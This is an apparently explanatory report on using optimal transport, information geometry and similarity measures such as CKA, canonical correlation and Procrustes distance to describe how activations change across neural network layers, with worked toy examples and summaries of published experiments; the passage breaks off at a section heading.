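# Optimal transport and information geometry as descriptions of computation across neural network layers

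## Layers, activations and what a geometric description should tell us

Optimal transport and information geometry are branches of mathematics that measure how far apart probability distributions are. Optimal transport finds the way to move one heap of mass into the shape of another with the least work. Information geometry treats a family of probability distributions as a space with its own notion of length, in which two distributions are close if telling them apart would take a lot of data. Researchers have applied both, along with some simpler tools, to the inside of neural networks. A network represents its input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, and changes that list in stages. Researchers hope that measuring how far, in what direction and by what route the points move will reveal something about what the network computes.

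Geometric descriptions of a network are easy to produce, because any set of points has distances between them and any sequence of points makes a path, whether or not these have anything to do with the network's output. So it helps to settle early on what is moving, what would count as a distance, and what a geometric description would have to do to be useful.

### From input to next-token probabilities

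A neural network is a sequence of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input in numerical form, and each later layer takes the output of the previous one. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input. If the layer has 768 units, the activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Most of the experiments to come concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and starts by looking up a vector for each token in the text. Each layer then computes two things for each token: an attention output, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The layer adds both to the vector already there. With h(ℓ) for a token's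 activation after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the attention output and m(ℓ) for the MLP output,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, applies this rule repeatedly to show that the activation at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers pass results to one another only through it.

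*VASAE* (2026) lists the sizes of two much-studied models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a token's displacement, defined as its activation after a layer minus its activation before it, is exactly what that layer contributed. In a network without a residual stream, neighbouring layers may have different numbers of units, in which case the subtraction is undefined.

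After the last layer the model has to turn a point into a prediction. It normalises the final activation (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

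With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) write the whole step as p = softmax(U · norm(h(L))), where U is the unembedding matrix and L is the last layer. To generate text, one samples a token from this distribution (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

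Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every score by the same factor sharpens or flattens them. Scores of 4, 2 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, therefore split the vector that meets the unembedding matrix into a direction, which fixes the ranking of the tokens, and a length, which fixes how sharply the probabilities favour the top ones. Because normalisation comes before the unembedding, doubling every number in the raw final activation moves the point a long way but leaves the prediction almost exactly the same. A much shorter move in another direction can swap the two leading tokens.

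Running many texts through the model and collecting the activations of a single layer gives a layer cloud, a set of points treated as a distribution. The cloud can be built in more than one way. Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, ran Wikipedia articles through Pythia-160m, a small open model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and collected activations at 242,015 positions. One version of the cloud has a point for each position. Another has a point for each distinct token, averaged over all its appearances, which leaves 25,268 points. Averaging removes most of the effect of context on a token, so a result about one cloud may not hold for the other.

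### What makes a function a distance

People compare activations with all sorts of scores and tend to call them all distances. The mathematical standard has three parts, which Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, apply to neural networks. A function d is a distance, or metric, if

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are equivalent;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry;
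- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than going straight.

Familiar scores fail these tests. KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another distribution q, is the sum over outcomes of p log(p/q), and it is not symmetric. It is 0.37 from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin, and 0.51 in the other direction.

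A plausible measure of distance can violate the triangle inequality. For example, three arrows might point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with each pair scored by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Each neighbouring pair scores 0.293, so the two steps from first to last add up to 0.586, but the first and last arrows score 1 when compared directly. The angle itself satisfies the inequality, since 45 plus 45 is 90. Williams and colleagues point out that several popular similarity scores for whole layers, among them centered kernel alignment (CKA), also violate the triangle inequality, and that taking the arccosine often fixes this. Without the fix, an analyst can find two layers that are both close to a third but far from each other, which makes it hard to sort layers into groups.

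To apply the first axiom, an analyst must decide which layers count as "equivalent". The order of a network's units is arbitrary, so the analyst may want to treat two layers as the same if they differ only in that order. The analyst can go further and ignore rotations, or any invertible linear map. Williams and colleagues derive a different distance from each choice.

There is a good argument for ignoring rotations of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. This argument works well for comparing two separately trained models. It is weaker for comparing two layers of one model, because a layer can rotate its activations without the later matrices rotating to match. That rotation may be the computation the layer performs.

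A function can also satisfy all the axioms without measuring anything of interest. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, give the example of a function that returns 0 for equivalent layers and 1 for all others. They also distinguish two meanings of "distance" that are easily confused: how far apart two inputs are within one layer, and how far apart two whole layers are, taking all inputs together.

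### Four questions and a rotating square

"How much does this layer change things?" sounds like one question. It is at least four.

To find how far tokens move through a layer, we can measure each token's displacement and average the lengths. This requires knowing which point before the layer corresponds to each point after it, which we always know in a network.

*How far did the whole cloud move?* The Wasserstein distance of optimal transport measures the least movement that would carry the first cloud onto the second, ignoring which point is which. It can never exceed the movement the network produced on the same tokens, since the network's own pairing of points is one of the candidates. The two amounts can also match simply because all the tokens shift together, since every pairing must include a common shift. Quemy found that a single shift common to all tokens accounts for 99% of the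 squared movement at the last layer of Pythia-160m.

A layer can change the relations among inputs by separating two that were close together or bringing together two that were far apart. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures this kind of change by comparing the table of similarities between pairs of inputs before and after the layer. Moving every point by the same distance in the same direction doesn't change their arrangement, however large that distance is.

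To tell whether a change in an activation matters to the output, we need to measure how the network's output probabilities respond to it. The Fisher metric does this for small changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) is a survey organized around the same distinction, between measures that compare activations and measures that compare outputs.

A small example, used throughout, keeps these questions separate. Suppose a layer represents each input as two numbers, and four inputs sit at the corners of a square: A at (1, 1), B at (−1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1). The next layer rotates every point 90 degrees anticlockwise, sending (x, y) to (−y, x).

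| Input | Before | After | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Each input moves by 2, the side length of the square. The set of occupied points stays the same, because A moves to where B was, B to where C was, and so on around. The displacements sum to zero, so there is no overall shift.

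Measures of how much a layer did will disagree without any of them being wrong. When a later section introduces a measure, we can apply it to the square to see which of the four questions it answers.

How the rotation affects the output depends on the network's next step, which we haven't yet specified. Suppose the network ends by answering "yes" when the first coordinate is positive. Before the rotation, A and D get a yes; after it, C and D do, so the answers for A and C have flipped. Now suppose the final step uses the second coordinate instead. After the rotation, A and D get a yes, the same answers the first rule gave on the original square. The same rotation therefore changes half the answers in the first network but only the format of the information in the second. Because the points are identical in both cases, telling them apart requires looking at what comes next, or changing an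 activation and observing the output.

This is a practical worry in real models too. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a search for warping in activations at the boundaries where numbers gain a digit. The warping was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but swapping activations in those layers changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The computational work happened earlier, while the pattern was still forming, so an analyst who chose the layers with the clearest geometry would have chosen the wrong ones.

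### Describing, predicting, intervening

The least demanding standard for a geometric account is description, which means defining a quantity, computing it on a real model and reporting the value. Much of the literature stops there. Haim and McNamee call earlier geometric work on language models largely descriptive, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that although researchers have discovered many shapes in activations, very little work has tested whether those shapes play a causal role in behaviour.

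A better account predicts things it was not fitted to, such as behaviour on new inputs, a pattern in another model, or the effect of an edit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's insides must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that work without these properties remains descriptive. Barez and colleagues propose testing explanations directly by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs, with and without the explanation, and measuring how much the explanation improves their accuracy.

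Haim and McNamee's own study is an example of how to meet this standard. In three models of seven to eight billion parameters, they compared the angles between activations with the differences between the resulting predictions. Among activations of different tokens, angle tracked these differences only in roughly the last third of the layers, while straight-line distance showed no stable link to them at any depth. This finding is descriptive, but it suggested a test. Turning an activation without changing its length should alter the answer in late layers but not in early ones.

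The experiment used 144 calendar prompts of the form "two months from March is". Turning the final token's activation towards the average direction for another answer worked in the late layers. Turning the activations of the input words failed at every depth, and so did edits that changed only an activation's length. These results are informative because any of them could have gone the other way. However, a test on a dozen month names cannot establish how well turning an activation compares with rewording the prompt as a way to change a model's answer.

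The most demanding standard applies when a geometric account guides an intervention, which must then outperform a simpler one. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed such methods at steering language models. Geometric methods usually have simpler alternatives of their own, such as a straight line in place of a curved shortest path, or a difference between two averages in place of a full transport map. Barez and colleagues would also include random directions as a baseline.

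This report calls a geometric account *metaphorical* when its geometric terms are never computed, or when the result could not have come out otherwise. Saying that layers "transport" meaning without specifying a cost or a pairing is metaphorical in the first sense. Saying that a network traces a path through the space of activations is metaphorical in the second, because this is true of every network, including one with random weights. Even "the network follows a shortest path" can be uninformative if the analyst is free to choose the metric afterwards, because any smooth curve that does not cross itself is a geodesic under some metric. An easy safeguard is to run the same measurement on an untrained copy of the model.

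Orgad and colleagues call an account *actionable* when it leads people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise. Here, those decisions include which layer of a model to monitor or delete, and whether to trust an answer. They grade work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it has been tested. They do not dismiss exploratory research that meets neither criterion, and there is no reason to dismiss it here.

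A geometric description can be actionable without being correct, though. An edit derived from a theory of curved space may work only because it pushes activations in roughly the right direction, as a much simpler edit would. Its success supports the theory only if the same edit without the geometry does worse.

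## Comparing whole layers: centered kernel alignment and its relatives

Subtracting one layer's activations from another's makes sense only if the two layers have the same number of units and each unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Units in separately trained networks do not correspond.

One way around this is to first compare the inputs with each other within each layer, then compare the layers. For 1,000 inputs, each layer yields a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities, whatever the layer's width. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists had already long used tables like these to compare brain areas, individuals and species. CKA scores how well two such tables agree, from 0 to 1. It remains one of the most widely used measures of its kind,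 according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

### Computing the score

Put the first layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the second layer's in a matrix Y, with the inputs in the same order. Linear CKA then takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both matrices, so that each layer cloud has its average at the origin.
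2. Form the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K(i, j) is the inner product of inputs i and j. It is positive when their activations lie in similar directions from the middle of the cloud, and negative when they lie in opposite ones.
3. Read each table as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)² ), where each sum is over all pairs of inputs.

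The inner product is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, and other kernels also work. The most common alternative, the RBF kernel, decreases with the distance between the points, so it can give more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kernels in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone since has used the linear version, which uses the inner product.

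The rotating square from the previous section is a simple first example. Its four corners already average to zero, so centring changes nothing. Corner A at (1, 1) has an inner product of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours B and D, and −2 with the opposite corner C. Rotating the square by 90 degrees moves every corner a distance of 2 but preserves lengths and angles, so the table of inner products stays the same and CKA is exactly 1.

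Multiplying every activation by the same number also leaves CKA at 1, as does adding the same vector to all of them, because centring removes that vector. The common shift that Quemy found in Pythia-160m would therefore not affect CKA.

If we now shrink the second coordinate of every corner to a tenth of its value, A moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). A's inner product with B drops from 0 to −0.99, and its inner product with D rises from 0 to 0.99. In the new table the corners look like two tight pairs, and the CKA between the original and rescaled layers is about 0.71. Yet the layer has lost no information, because a linear classifier can still read both coordinates if it gives the second one ten times the weight.

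Conversely, CKA can be close to 1 even when a layer discards information. Suppose four inputs have coordinates (10a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1, and the next layer deletes b. The inner products between inputs are 101, 99, −99 and −101 before the deletion, and 100, 100, −100 and −100 after it. CKA between the two layers is about 0.99995, although no later layer can recover b.

So the harmless change costs 0.29 and the destructive one costs 0.00005. To see why, it helps to break each cloud into its principal components, which are the directions along which it spreads, ordered from the most variance to the least. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can be written as

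CKA = Σ λ(i) μ(j) ⟨u(i), v(j)⟩² / √( Σ λ(i)² · Σ μ(j)² ).

Here λ(i) is the variance of the first layer's i-th component, and u(i) is the vector of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. μ(j) and v(j) are the same quantities for the second layer. Each match between components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. In the last example, a has 100 times the variance of b, so agreement about a counts 10,000 times as much as agreement about b, even though the network may not rely on a more than on b.

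### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds one direction in each layer such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and the analyst averages the correlations. Because CCA can stretch and mix units freely, its result stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning one that a later layer could undo.

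Procrustes distance allows less freedom. It rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

This version is sensitive to size. If the analyst first scales both clouds to the same overall size, the natural distance is an angle, ranging from 0 degrees, for clouds of identical shape, to 90 degrees. The table compares the three measures on the cases above. A perfect match is 1 for the two scores and 0 for the angle.

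| | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rotation and reflection | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores uniform scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores every invertible linear map | no | yes | no |
| Square turned by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| Second coordinate shrunk to a tenth | 0.71 | 1 | 39° |
| b deleted from (10a, b) | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 5.7° |

Canonical correlation seems to work best on these toy cases. Its score stays at the maximum under the harmless shrinking and halves when one of two coordinates disappears. There is also a decent argument for using it in real networks, because a network's output does not change if an invertible matrix A transforms a layer's activations and the next layer's weights absorb the inverse of A.

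Kornblith and colleagues had two replies. First, they proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the layer contains. This happens because some invertible linear map will carry any such set of activations exactly onto any other. The problem arises in practice, since some convolutional layers (the kind that image classifiers use) have more units than the training set has images.

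Their second reply concerns training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer will learn. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to agree about their largest components, and a measure unaffected by stretching discards this agreement.

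The second reply is convincing if the question is what networks have in common after training, but less so if the question is what information the later layers of a single trained network can still use, because those layers can give a small coordinate a large weight.

### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues then ran a test that any useful measure should pass. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another and counted how often the two were at the same depth.

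CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which measures how well one layer's activations predict the other's. Plain mean canonical correlation was right 1.4% of the time, and none of its variants exceeded 15.1%.

These numbers did a lot to make CKA popular, but the gap depends on the type of network. On transformers, where every layer has the same width, all the measures identified layers reasonably well, and one form of canonical correlation did slightly better than linear CKA.

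The same paper introduced a plot that researchers still use, a grid coloured by the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. Kornblith and colleagues plotted this grid for a network they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that some of the depth was wasted. A check that did not use CKA supported this. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

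### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, drew these heat maps for a large family of ResNets, image classifiers whose layers add to a running total much as a transformer's do. The maps for small ResNets showed a checkerboard pattern. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared in the later layers, meaning that a long run of layers all had very high CKA with one another. The paper calls this the block structure.

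The blocks seemed to be a sign of excess capacity, since they also appeared in narrower networks when the training set was smaller. Inside a block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing it from the activations nearly erased the block. Classifiers trained on successive layers inside a block barely improved from one layer to the next, and deleting some of those layers did little harm to accuracy.

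Layers outside the blocks resembled their counterparts in other training runs, but the blocks differed from run to run. If a block recorded something important about the data, we would expect a second run on the same data to produce a similar block.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the block structure to a small group of test images. Most images sat close together along the dominant component, but this group lay far out, with some images orders of magnitude farther than the median. In one run these images all had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones.

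Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the CKA calculation removed the blocks in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. Another test used plain single-colour images, made by copying one corner pixel across the whole picture. In the network with the blue group, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, and solid white images produced much smaller ones. In the network with the white group, the effects of the two colours were reversed.

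So the bright square came from a few images with enormous activations. CKA weights components by variance, so those images dominated the tables, and the layers looked alike because they all passed along the same few outliers. The layers were much less similar on the remaining 90% of images.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a harder version of the same collection with 100 classes. They warn against reading too much into the improvement, because the penalty may have had other effects.

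Some of the first paper's evidence that many layers were redundant still holds, because it came from the classifiers and the deletions, which don't rely on CKA. But anyone who looked only at the heat map would have concluded that dozens of layers barely changed the arrangement of the images, which was false for most images.

### Changing the score without changing the network

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much damage a few points can do. Take a layer cloud of n points, copy it, and move a single point of the copy further and further away in any direction. The linear CKA between original and copy approaches

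(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / mean ‖x‖²) × √D,

where x is the moved point's original position relative to the centre, and D is the effective number of dimensions the cloud occupies. For the square, moving one corner to infinity gives ⅓ × 1 × √2, or 0.47. For 10,000 points in a cloud with 100 effective dimensions, moving one typical point brings the score down to about 0.001, with 9,999 points exactly where they were.

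The theorem also covers groups of points, where the practical concern is greater. One experiment used the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 network. Some of the points were shifted in a direction that crossed no class boundaries, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. CKA between the two sets quickly fell to nearly zero as the shift grew. The activation of a single image had to be moved a long way to have a similar effect.

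Next they retrained a network to keep its original outputs while pushing its grid of CKA scores towards a heat map of their choice. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version with high CKA between its first and last layers scored 85.4%, and one with high CKA between all layers scored 85.5%. Other versions produced recognisable heat maps of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also removed the blocks from the heat maps of wide ResNets, whose accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points. In one of the altered networks, they found that training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else, which is the change the theorem describes.

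This does not count against every heat map, since ordinary training does not aim at a target heat map, and Davari and colleagues say that some of their transformations may never come up in practice. Still, the blue and white backgrounds show that a mild version of the problem arises without anyone intending it. The retrained networks also show that neither a heat map's pattern nor a network's behaviour determines the other.

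A high CKA score can also mislead. The same paper compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels, which could only memorise, and with an untrained one. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA with one another, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. This seems to conflict with the finding of Kornblith and colleagues that trained networks resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones, but both results are probably right. An early layer has done little to the image, so two early layers can score well simply because both still reflect the arrangement of the raw images.

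### Correcting for too few inputs

CKA also has a statistical bias, which can be corrected: it can score unrelated representations as similar when there are few inputs relative to units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a formula that puts the CKA of two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with P units and N inputs, at roughly P / (P + N + 1). With 4,096 units, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the score is about 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than random numbers do, so the bias is smaller for them but still present.

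The trouble comes from the diagonals of the two tables, where each entry is the inner product of an input with itself. These entries are never negative, so any two tables agree there to some extent. The corrected score leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the remaining sums. It stays close to zero for unrelated data and can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues showed why the correction matters by comparing two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings, so that the response to one picture was paired with the network's activation for another, the uncorrected score hardly changed, while the corrected score dropped to zero, as it should. With the pictures in the right order, the corrected score showed a small similarity for brain scans (fMRI) and none for magnetic recordings (MEG). Without the shuffled control, the uncorrected scores would have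 looked like a respectable match for both.

The correction does not address outliers, though. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used the corrected formula in both of their papers, and the blocks still appeared.

### Using a true distance

Another remedy is to replace CKA with a proper distance: Procrustes distance, the arccosine of CKA, or the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. The arccosine of CKA can also measure the length of a network's path through its layers.

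Williams and colleagues checked how often a common dissimilarity score, one minus the mean canonical correlation, violates the triangle inequality in practice. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among image networks from a large public benchmark, about one pair in ten was. Hierarchical clustering of the brain regions with this score gave a noticeably different tree from clustering with the proper distance.

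Having a proper distance also let Williams and colleagues give each of 2,000 networks a position in ordinary Euclidean space, so that the gaps between positions roughly matched the distances between the networks' layers. From these positions they could predict a network's test accuracy moderately well, even when they used only the first layer, whose architecture was the same in every network. This is one of the few cases in which comparing whole layers has predicted something that the comparison did not measure.

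A distance can satisfy the axioms and still respond too little to some changes and too much to others. In the example with b deleted, Procrustes gives an angle of 5.7 degrees, compared with 0.57 for CKA. This is an improvement, because a now counts 100 times as much as b instead of 10,000 times, but 5.7 degrees out of 90 is still small. Outliers also remain a problem. For example, moving one corner of the square to infinity gives a Procrustes angle of 55 degrees. And the more kinds of change a distance ignores, the more inputs are needed to estimate it. One of the distances that Williams and colleagues tested was still rising after 10,000 images.

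Klabunde and colleagues describe a comparison on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, in which Procrustes generally tracked the networks' behaviour more closely than CKA. In a second comparison, which altered networks by deleting units, CKA and Procrustes both beat canonical correlation, and no measure came first in every test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) takes a more direct approach, joining the front of one network to the back of another and testing how well the result works. It reports that CKA's values were hard to interpret alongside the stitching results, and that a variant of CKA sometimes departed from those results significantly. A later section takes up the larger question of whether similar layers imply similar computation.

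### When the measures disagree

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and saying which notion of similarity each one captures. This is sensible, but it leaves the analyst with several answers. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt pointed out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that the popular measures disagreed even about whether two deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

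Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, looked for a way to choose among similarity measures. They took 35 image models from known families, each sharing an architecture and a style of training, and tested which measures rate models from the same family as more alike than models from different families. They scored each measure by the difference between its average similarity within families and across families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity values.

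Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, scored 3.95. Linear CKA scored 3.91, as expected, because the two are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring. Soft matching, which uses optimal transport to pair the units of one network with those of another, scored 3.59. The transport here is between units instead of between inputs. Measures that allow any linear map from one layer to the other did worse.

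Wu and colleagues also merged the measures. Each measure produces a network of similarities among the models, and their procedure strengthens links found in several of these networks and weakens links found in only one. The merged network separated the model families more sharply than any single measure did. On brain scans from four people, merging also gave a clearer ordering of the visual areas.

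This is useful for sorting models into families. It is weaker evidence about which measure is right in general, because a measure can score well on the test by detecting any difference between architectures, whether or not it matters to what the models compute. If two networks with different architectures solve a task in the same way, some measure ought to rate them as similar, but doing so would lower that measure's score on this test.

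CKA also depends on the choice of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models that had similar activations on one dataset did not always have them on another, and pairs with middling scores varied most. Models trained without labels, by methods such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image, gave the most consistent results, while architecture and size made little difference to consistency. Similarity in activations correlated strongly with similarity in accuracy on datasets with a single subject, such as one kind of object, but unreliably on broader ones.

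In that study, linear CKA, CKA with an RBF kernel and RSA largely agreed. All three start from a table of similarities between inputs. The serious disagreements are between measures of this kind and measures that allow arbitrary linear maps, such as canonical correlation. Reporting RSA alongside CKA therefore adds little as a check. Adding a measure from the other group, or changing the dataset, is a harder test.

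### Layers that briefly resemble human judgements

One of the tables can come from people instead of a network, since psychologists have asked people how similar pairs of colours, musical tones or tastes seem to them. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had already asked language models for such judgements in words. The answers from GPT-3 and its successors recovered the colour wheel and the spiral on which people arrange musical pitch.

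Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, used the models' internal activations instead. They gave short prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", each with a different colour code, to four open models with three to eight billion parameters, and collected the last token's activation at every layer. For each layer, they used RSA to correlate a table of dissimilarities between colours with the human one. They also flattened both tables into two-dimensional maps and used a Procrustes score to measure how well the maps matched after a rotation.

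Colours were only partly ordered in the early layers. In the early-middle layers they formed a ring much like the human colour wheel, which broke up later. Three of the four models followed this pattern, but in Qwen-3-4B the match to the human wheel temporarily recovered in the deeper layers before falling again. Musical tones formed an arc in the middle layers that later lost its shape. Emotions formed an arrangement close to the one psychologists use, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, and this arrangement held up better in the late layers.

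The results for taste show why it is useful to compute both scores. The Procrustes score was high, but the RSA score was low. The paper concludes that the models capture the overall layout of tastes but not the finer relations between pairs. But the Procrustes score compares the flattened maps, while RSA uses the full tables, so the good fit between maps may be partly due to the information lost in flattening.

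The late decline also has more than one explanation. Singh and Chopra suggest that the later layers specialise for the model's task, which is to predict the next token. The next word after a colour code may well be the same whichever colour the code names. If so, keeping the colours distinct in the late layers would do little to help the prediction at that position, and the ring might persist into later layers if the prompt asked for the colour's name. Singh and Chopra call their study descriptive and say that a match with human judgements is not evidence of human-like perception. They did not test whether the models use the ring, which would mean moving an activation around it and checking whether the model then describes a different colour.

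## Depth as a path: distances, angles and trajectories

CKA compares layers two at a time. Researchers can combine these comparisons by treating a network's layers as points on a path, then measuring the path's length and bends and comparing it with the shortest path between the same endpoints. They call such a path a trajectory, but they use the word for two different things.

A *layer path* runs through an abstract space in which each point is a possible layer, represented by its whole table of similarities among inputs. The path has one point for each of the model's layers. A *token path* follows a single token's activation through the residual stream, so it runs through the model's own activation space, which has, say, 768 or 4,096 dimensions.

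Suppose two successive layers each rotate the square by 90 degrees. Corner A moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and then to (−1, −1), so its own path has length 4 and a right-angled bend. The layer path has length zero because rotation preserves every similarity between inputs.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes "vertical" token paths like this one, which describe depth, from "horizontal" ones, which follow the newest token at one fixed layer while the model generates text.

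### Angular CKA as distance on a sphere

CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of similarities, so its arccosine is the angle itself. Williams and colleagues showed that this angle, angular CKA, is a proper distance. It takes three steps to see why it is also the length of a path:

1. Centre a layer's activations and form the table K = XXᵀ, as for plain CKA.
2. Divide K by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rescaled table has length 1, so it is a point on a sphere of radius 1.
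3. For two layers with rescaled tables K and L, CKA is Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) = cos θ, and the distance is θ = arccos(CKA).

On a sphere of radius 1, the angle between two points, in radians, equals the length of the shortest arc between them. The geodesic from K to L is that arc, and its points are

γ(t) = [ sin((1 − t)θ) K + sin(tθ) L ] / sin θ, with t running from 0 to 1.

For three layers X, Y and Z, the angles obey a rule from spherical trigonometry:

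cos θ(X, Z) = cos θ(X, Y) cos θ(Y, Z) + c sin θ(X, Y) sin θ(Y, Z).

Here c is the cosine of the interior angle at Y, the angle between the direction back to X and the direction on to Z. At 180 degrees the path goes straight on, and at 0 degrees it doubles back. Because c is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least cos(θ(X, Y) + θ(Y, Z)). So θ(X, Z) is at most θ(X, Y) + θ(Y, Z), which is the triangle inequality.

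The square's table is the sum of two parts, one from each coordinate. The parts have equal size and are at right angles to each other, so the table is at 45 degrees to each part. If the network should answer "yes" when the first coordinate is positive, the table for the correct answers is the first part alone. The square is therefore 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians, from the correct answers, and the geodesic towards them gradually shrinks the second coordinate. At the halfway point, that coordinate is 0.64 of its original size.

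Now suppose the next layer keeps both coordinates and adds a third, equal to their product. This new layer is 35 degrees from the previous one and 55 degrees from the answers, so the path is 90 degrees long, twice the shortest route. Its interior angle at the new layer is 60 degrees. The first step, projected onto the geodesic from the previous layer to the answers, makes no progress towards them.

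### Why a path needs small steps

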